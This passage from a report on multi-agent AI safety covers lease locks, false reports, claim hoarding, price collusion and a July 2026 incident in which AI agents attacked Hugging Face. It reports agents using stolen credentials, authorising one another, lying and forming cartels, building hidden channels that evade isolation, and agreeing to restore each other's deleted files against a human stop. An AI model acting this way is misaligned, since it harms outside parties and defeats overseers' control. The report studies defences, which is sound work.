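| Arrangement | Broke the existing task | Completed the new task | Did both tasks safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to protect existing tasks | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| List of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
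| Simple lock without an owner | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The simple lock made no difference because it only made agents act one at a time, so an agent could wait its turn and then destroy the existing task's work. The forbidden list was too strict and refused even harmless uses of the listed operations. LeaseGuard did best where tasks compete for capacity, such as memory. It succeeded in 46 of those 48 trials, while the instruction never led to a safe result. LeaseGuard did so well partly because it could let both tasks run with a limit on the new one.

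When LeaseGuard refused an action, it usually offered an alternative, and the agents completed their task using the alternative in 73 of 81 attempts. LeaseGuard's decision took less than a millisecond, while a second model call took one to three seconds.

An early version let an agent act as the owner if it supplied the owner's task number, so an agent with a forged number could break the existing task. The later version also checks whom the agent is acting for, using information that the model can't write.

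LeaseGuard still lets another agent destroy a healthy task's work if the task fails to renew its lease and the lease expires. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking whether the task is alive before treating an expired lease as free. This protects slow tasks, but a task that never finishes could again hold a resource forever.

The test was also easy in some ways, because the models had only 0.6 and 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and picked their actions from a short list. A more capable agent with direct access to the machine could bypass LeaseGuard. The agents in Anthropic's server conflict had such access, so LeaseGuard would have helped only if Anthropic had removed that access. Even then, a lease would have stopped the sabotage but not settled which language to use, so a person would still have had to decide between the users.

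### False reports

A rule can also fail because an agent gets false information about whether the rule applies. LeaseGuard checks a task's health directly, but agents often have to rely on what others tell them. Anthropic's experiment with one lying scout, described earlier, tested how well agents cope with false reports.

The agent made 10 to 15 decisions in each episode, such as which of two roads to take. Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the north road and 50 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 60 for the north road, and a third scout lies and reports 20. An agent that averages the reports gets about 47 and wrongly chooses the south road, but one that notices the third scout contradicting the other two can ignore that scout from then on.

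Anthropic compared models with these two strategies, and newer models came closer to the second. The experiment is a fairly mild test because the liar lied at a fixed rate. A more careful liar could build trust by telling the truth in small matters and lie only when a decision was important.

Comparing reports works only if the agent can tell how many separate sources they come from. If one honest scout and one liar contradict each other, the agent knows that one of them is wrong but not which. On a board where agents can create as many names as they like, a liar could post the same false report under four names and outvote three honest agents. It could also use the extra names to pose as the committed minority that overturns a convention.

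Honest agents can also repeat one another's errors. When Shapira and colleagues sent two agents an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's Discord account, both correctly suspected a trick. But they confirmed their suspicion by asking the owner on Discord, where a real thief would have given the same answer. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account. On the July board, an agent predicted a wave of machine resets from the gap between two earlier ones and persuaded others to hurry their plans. No wave came at that time. METR also describes an earlier prediction that other agents quickly disproved, so agents on the board could correct errors when one of them had the data to check.

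Sharing warnings can still help. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When the agents compared notes, the one that refused pointed out that the researcher was making the same series of requests to both, a pattern neither could have seen alone, and the other became more careful. But in a later test, a researcher posing as the owner of the agent Ash invented an emergency about a dangerous person, and Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts. A channel for warnings needs some way to check them, such as a link to the original request, or it will spread false accusations as quickly as real warnings.

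### Hoarded claims and endless vetoes

An agent can also block others by overusing its right to claim tasks. Suppose ten agents share a list of 30 tasks that take 20 minutes each. Together they could finish in an hour. If one agent claims all 30, the work will take ten hours and the other nine will have nothing to do. The agent needn't intend any harm, since claiming a task takes one message and an agent trying to complete as many tasks as possible may leave none for others.

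The usual remedies for forgotten locks don't fully work against an agent that holds claims on purpose. If claims expire after an hour, the agent can renew them. If the system requires some progress before each renewal, the agent can fake it by changing a comment in the code. A limit on open claims is more reliable. If there are 30 tasks and each agent can claim two, 28 stay available to the others. But an agent that can invent names could claim all 30 under 15 names, so the system has to control the names as well.

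Agents can overuse a shared resource when requests are free, as they did when they flooded the job queue with 2.4 million requests. Shapira and colleagues also found that people with no authority over an agent could use up its owner's resources. One researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, but the agents also started background programs with no end date. Another researcher filled an agent's mail server by sending just over ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the agent never warned its owner. A fixed end date for every background program and a storage limit for every sender would have contained both problems.

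Repeated vetoes are harder to limit because some of them prevent real harm. In the hold protocol described earlier, each agent that may object can delay a restart by up to 25 minutes, with 20 for its hold and five for the new objection period. If anyone could join the list of objectors, an agent with ten invented names could add more than four hours of delay. The registry therefore has to lock the list before the proposal opens.

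Requiring a reason for each objection helps if others can check the reason quickly, as when it points to the line in a report program that reads a database. It helps less when the reason is a matter of judgement, because a language model can write a new and plausible objection in seconds, while the owner may need an hour to find out that it is groundless. If groundless objections are common, the owner will probably start to ignore objections, and may then miss an important one.

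A limit on the number of objections avoids this, but it can stop an agent from objecting again when it has good reason to. Suppose agent B uses its only hold to protect a test, then discovers that the restart would also erase a customer's data. The registry would refuse a second hold. B could still ask the owner to veto the restart, so the owner has to be someone who reads such messages in time.

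## When does good coordination among agents harm everyone else?

A coordination rule can do harm even if nobody forges or abuses it. In July 2026, the agent JAN183411 gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and asked the other agents on the message board to hold while it prepared to copy out a dataset. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the others respected the hold, and one reasoned that it should wait for a go-ahead. The hold worked as intended, but Hugging Face would have been better off if the agents had ignored it. At another point, an agent complained that a rival had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its queue. This failure to coordinate probably slowed the attack.

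A rule works for a group if it helps the members get what they want. It is legitimate for the people it affects if they, or someone entitled to decide for them, have accepted it. Harm alone doesn't make a rule illegitimate. For example, a shop that cuts its prices takes customers from its rivals, but under market rules that the rivals also rely on. Hugging Face hadn't accepted any rule that allowed the attack, and OpenAI, which ran the agents, hadn't authorised it.

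### A price floor by round three

Anthropic found a more ordinary example in a Bertrand pricing game, where sellers of the same product each set a price and customers look for the cheapest. Each experiment had three to eight agents. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit.

Suppose the wholesale price is 10, and each round 120 customers buy one item each from the cheapest seller, as long as it costs no more than 16. If three sellers all charge 16, they share a profit of 720, or 240 each. If one of them drops its price to 15.99, it gets every customer and earns 718.80. The sellers have the same reason to undercut each other at any lower price until almost no profit is left. If they compete only once, the price should end up at 10, or a cent above it.

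Repetition changes this because the others can retaliate. Let δ be the probability of another round after each one, and suppose the sellers charge 16 until somebody undercuts them, then charge 10 for ever. With n sellers, keeping to the high price earns each of them (720/n)/(1 − δ) on average. Undercutting earns about 720 once and nothing afterwards. The high price therefore lasts if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

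Collusion should be harder in larger groups, because each seller gives up a larger share of the market by not undercutting. To sustain collusion, three sellers need at least a two-thirds chance of another round, and eight need at least 87.5%.

Anthropic's agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listing. Such a listing helps customers compare prices, but it also lets sellers see at once when somebody undercuts them.

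The result with the private channel is the clearer of the two. Identical sellers in a competitive market would also charge identical prices, and copies of one model may pick the same number without coordinating. Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion but doesn't say what they were. The evidence would be stronger if the price were well above wholesale and the sellers punished anyone who undercut it.

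The sellers have the same incentives as players in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, where keeping an agreement counted as a success and affected nobody outside the game. In the example above, however, customers pay 720 more per round than they would at the wholesale price, so a test that adds up only the agents' earnings would give a cartel a perfect score.

Training can make such behaviour more or less likely. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude lied to others, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete in business. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. But similar agents don't always collude. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's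 agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their own rewards.

### Whose permission did the agents seek?

When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the July board for at least four hours. METR found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Participation was about 20% until an agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, then rose rapidly.

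This doesn't prove that the agents were obeying the group. METR's analysis agents also classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
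| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of them hoped to learn something useful for their own tasks, and far fewer mentioned an assignment or their peers. The agents on the board were also unrepresentative. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved, compared with 22% of the benchmark as a whole (198 of 898 tasks). Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to persuade than others.

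The agents' reasoning about permission is better evidence that they treated the board as an authority. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service. In METR's paraphrase, it noted that there were no holds and that the board wasn't prohibiting their use outside Hugging Face. It took its peers' lack of objection as permission to use somebody else's account. Another admitted that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving "peers doing it" as one reason. A third paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and OpenAI reports that another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

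The agent that dropped its plan to email a researcher after a veto had also let its peers make a decision that belonged to people, though the result was better. When an agent saw a private key exposed in some logs, it called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the board.

METR searched all of its transcripts for agents that tried to alert people or considered doing so. It found ten cases, of which it counts only three to six as real, and none of those agents ended up alerting anyone. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." A few agents held back in other ways. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials.

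These counts come mostly from GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the models involved, and its searches could miss cases. One search for tampered transcripts missed tampering by the board's own founder. The definition of taking part in the attack was also broad and included preparations such as looking for exposed credentials, and some agents may have joined only briefly. The percentages are therefore rough, but reporting would still be very rare even if the searches missed several cases of it.

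In a more worrying error, an analysis agent accepted other agents' idea of who could give permission. It was reviewing a case in which an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description. The reviewer suggested that an earlier analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the board.

### Can developers keep agents apart?

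OpenAI responded to the incident by further isolating the sandboxes (the virtual machines in which agents work), tightening limits on internet access and increasing monitoring of agents' reasoning. It accepts communication between agents and trains models to work together through an official tool, but it objects to agents with separate tasks creating their own channels. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also calls for several independent safeguards, because agents may find a gap in any single one.

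These agents were already supposed to be isolated, yet they had a new message board two days after OpenAI wiped the old one. They wrote messages into a service they needed to install software, and agents could use almost any shared service in a similar way. Anderson predicts, plausibly, that repeatedly clearing such boards will favour the groups that are most persistent and hardest to detect.

OpenAI can reply that its July response wasn't a fair test of whether treating a hidden channel as an incident works. An internal team had noticed activity on a board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security response didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. The wipe was a side effect of repairing the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Responding quickly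 in May might have stopped the behaviour before more training reinforced it.

OpenAI also has some evidence for its other safeguards. In preliminary experiments, agents using the control program and instructions from its products tried to compromise outside infrastructure less than 1% as often as agents using the simpler research version. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the attack. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, so outside researchers should repeat them on attacks that the safeguards' designers haven't seen.

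Isolation also takes time and effort. The strict controls OpenAI introduced during the investigation slowed its research. Isolation also can't prevent the collusion in Anthropic's market, where the sellers had no private channel and needed only the public prices.

### A forum that people can read

If agents are going to communicate anyway, developers could give them an official place to do it. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practices and protocols, as a possible remedy for failures like the flooded job queue. It warns that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

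An official forum makes sense for the queue, because agents that can agree on whose turn it is have less reason to keep sending requests. In the pricing game, however, being able to talk made collusion easier. A forum would at least leave a record. A marketplace operator who reads the sellers' messages can see them agree on a minimum price, while matching prices are much harder to interpret without messages.

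OpenAI's account of how the hidden boards began is a serious argument against this approach, because it suggests that more practice with an official forum could lead agents to create more unofficial ones. OpenAI believes that agents first learned the value of collaboration from training with the official tool, then looked for other ways to collaborate when it was unavailable. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

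Supporters of a forum can reply that the agents improvised when they had no permitted channel, and that training then rewarded them for it. Both explanations fit what happened. Researchers could tell them apart by training some agents with a forum and others without one, then giving both groups tasks with no permitted channel and counting the hidden channels each group creates.

Somebody also has to read the forum, which can be expensive. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse a single incident. For routine monitoring, Anderson recommends a model from a different family than the agents, because similar models may make the same mistakes. Developers could also limit how much agents post and require each post to have fixed fields for the action, the owner and anyone outside the group it affects.

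### Reputation, courts and outsiders

Human traders can also agree to cheat their customers, but they risk their reputations and may end up in court. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". On this view, developers need to improve each agent and also build institutions around them.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that better individual agents may not be enough because safety often fails to carry over from the members to the group. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that each agent can be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or stop it, while the group as a whole is not.

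On the July board, two agents that each kept a modified file in a shared store agreed to watch each other's file and restore it if it disappeared. According to METR, the purpose was to preserve the files if either agent crashed or exited. But if a person had stopped one agent and deleted its file, the other could have put the file back, even if neither agent would have resisted being stopped.

But an institution can also help agents collude. If sellers rate one another, they may give the best ratings to those who respect the price floor, so reputation would help enforce the cartel. Reputation also requires each agent to have a lasting identity, and people can copy or repurpose an agent at will. In CoopEval, reputation increased cooperation much less than contracts or mediation did.

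These problems are smaller if the institution is open to outsiders and holds companies responsible. Customers could complain about a price floor, and a company like Hugging Face could demand compensation from whoever ran the agents that attacked it. Companies are easier to hold responsible than agents because they can't change their names as easily and have money to lose. Such a system would rely mostly on ordinary law, with better records of which agent acted for whom.

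Training still involves a tradeoff. Anderson warns that agents trained to defer to a group may collude more readily, while agents trained to resist outside influence may refuse to give up their goals and escalate conflicts, as Anthropic's agents did when they fought over one server.

### Which decisions should stay with people?

Agents can reasonably settle among themselves who edits a file next. They shouldn't be able to authorise one another to use an outsider's account or system, because that permission isn't theirs to give. They also shouldn't be able to cancel a stop that a person has ordered.

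Holds between agents expire under the protocol described earlier, but a person's stop should last until an authorised person lifts it. This gives up some liveness because a mistaken stop could leave harmless work idle all night, so somebody has to be on duty to correct it.

The stop also has to work from somewhere the agents can't reach. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator access to the package service on June 26, forged administrator credentials on July 13 and had taken over one of the company's computing clusters by July 19. They could probably have lifted a stop that depended only on those systems. The stop must also cover everything the agents have started, including background programs and arrangements to restore one another's files.

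Agents may not recognise that they have been stopped. When Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, one agent considered making a new access token for another service. In METR's paraphrase, another interpreted an error message as a sign that the service was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered. A clear notice that a person had ended the work would remove this excuse, though the system would still have to enforce the stop.

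People also need to hear about problems early enough to use their authority. Since some agents saw no way to report what they had found, developers could give every agent a tool that sends a message to a person on duty. Few of the July agents considered reporting, so agents would probably also need training and clear instructions on using the tool.

How far a stop reaches depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three levels of governance:

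| Level | Who governs the agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs them all | A company's internal system for insurance claims |
| Federated | Several organisations follow agreed rules | A shared marketplace |
| Open | No central authority | Agents that meet on the public internet |

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out which level a system belongs to, choose controls to match, decide whether to deploy it at all, and recognise the limits of their own power to act. For policymakers, they identify who can deal with each risk and which risks nobody can deal with. They make no policy recommendations, and their report doesn't commit the government to anything.

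The levels describe how the agents are governed, which isn't always a good guide to who might get hurt. OpenAI ran all the agents on the July board, so that system was singular and OpenAI could shut it down, but the agents still reached a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran them. In a shared market, each seller's owner can stop only its own agent and would lose money by ending a profitable price floor. The marketplace operator could step in, but it may also profit from high prices if it earns a commission on sales. Customers would then need a regulator with the power to stop all the sellers.
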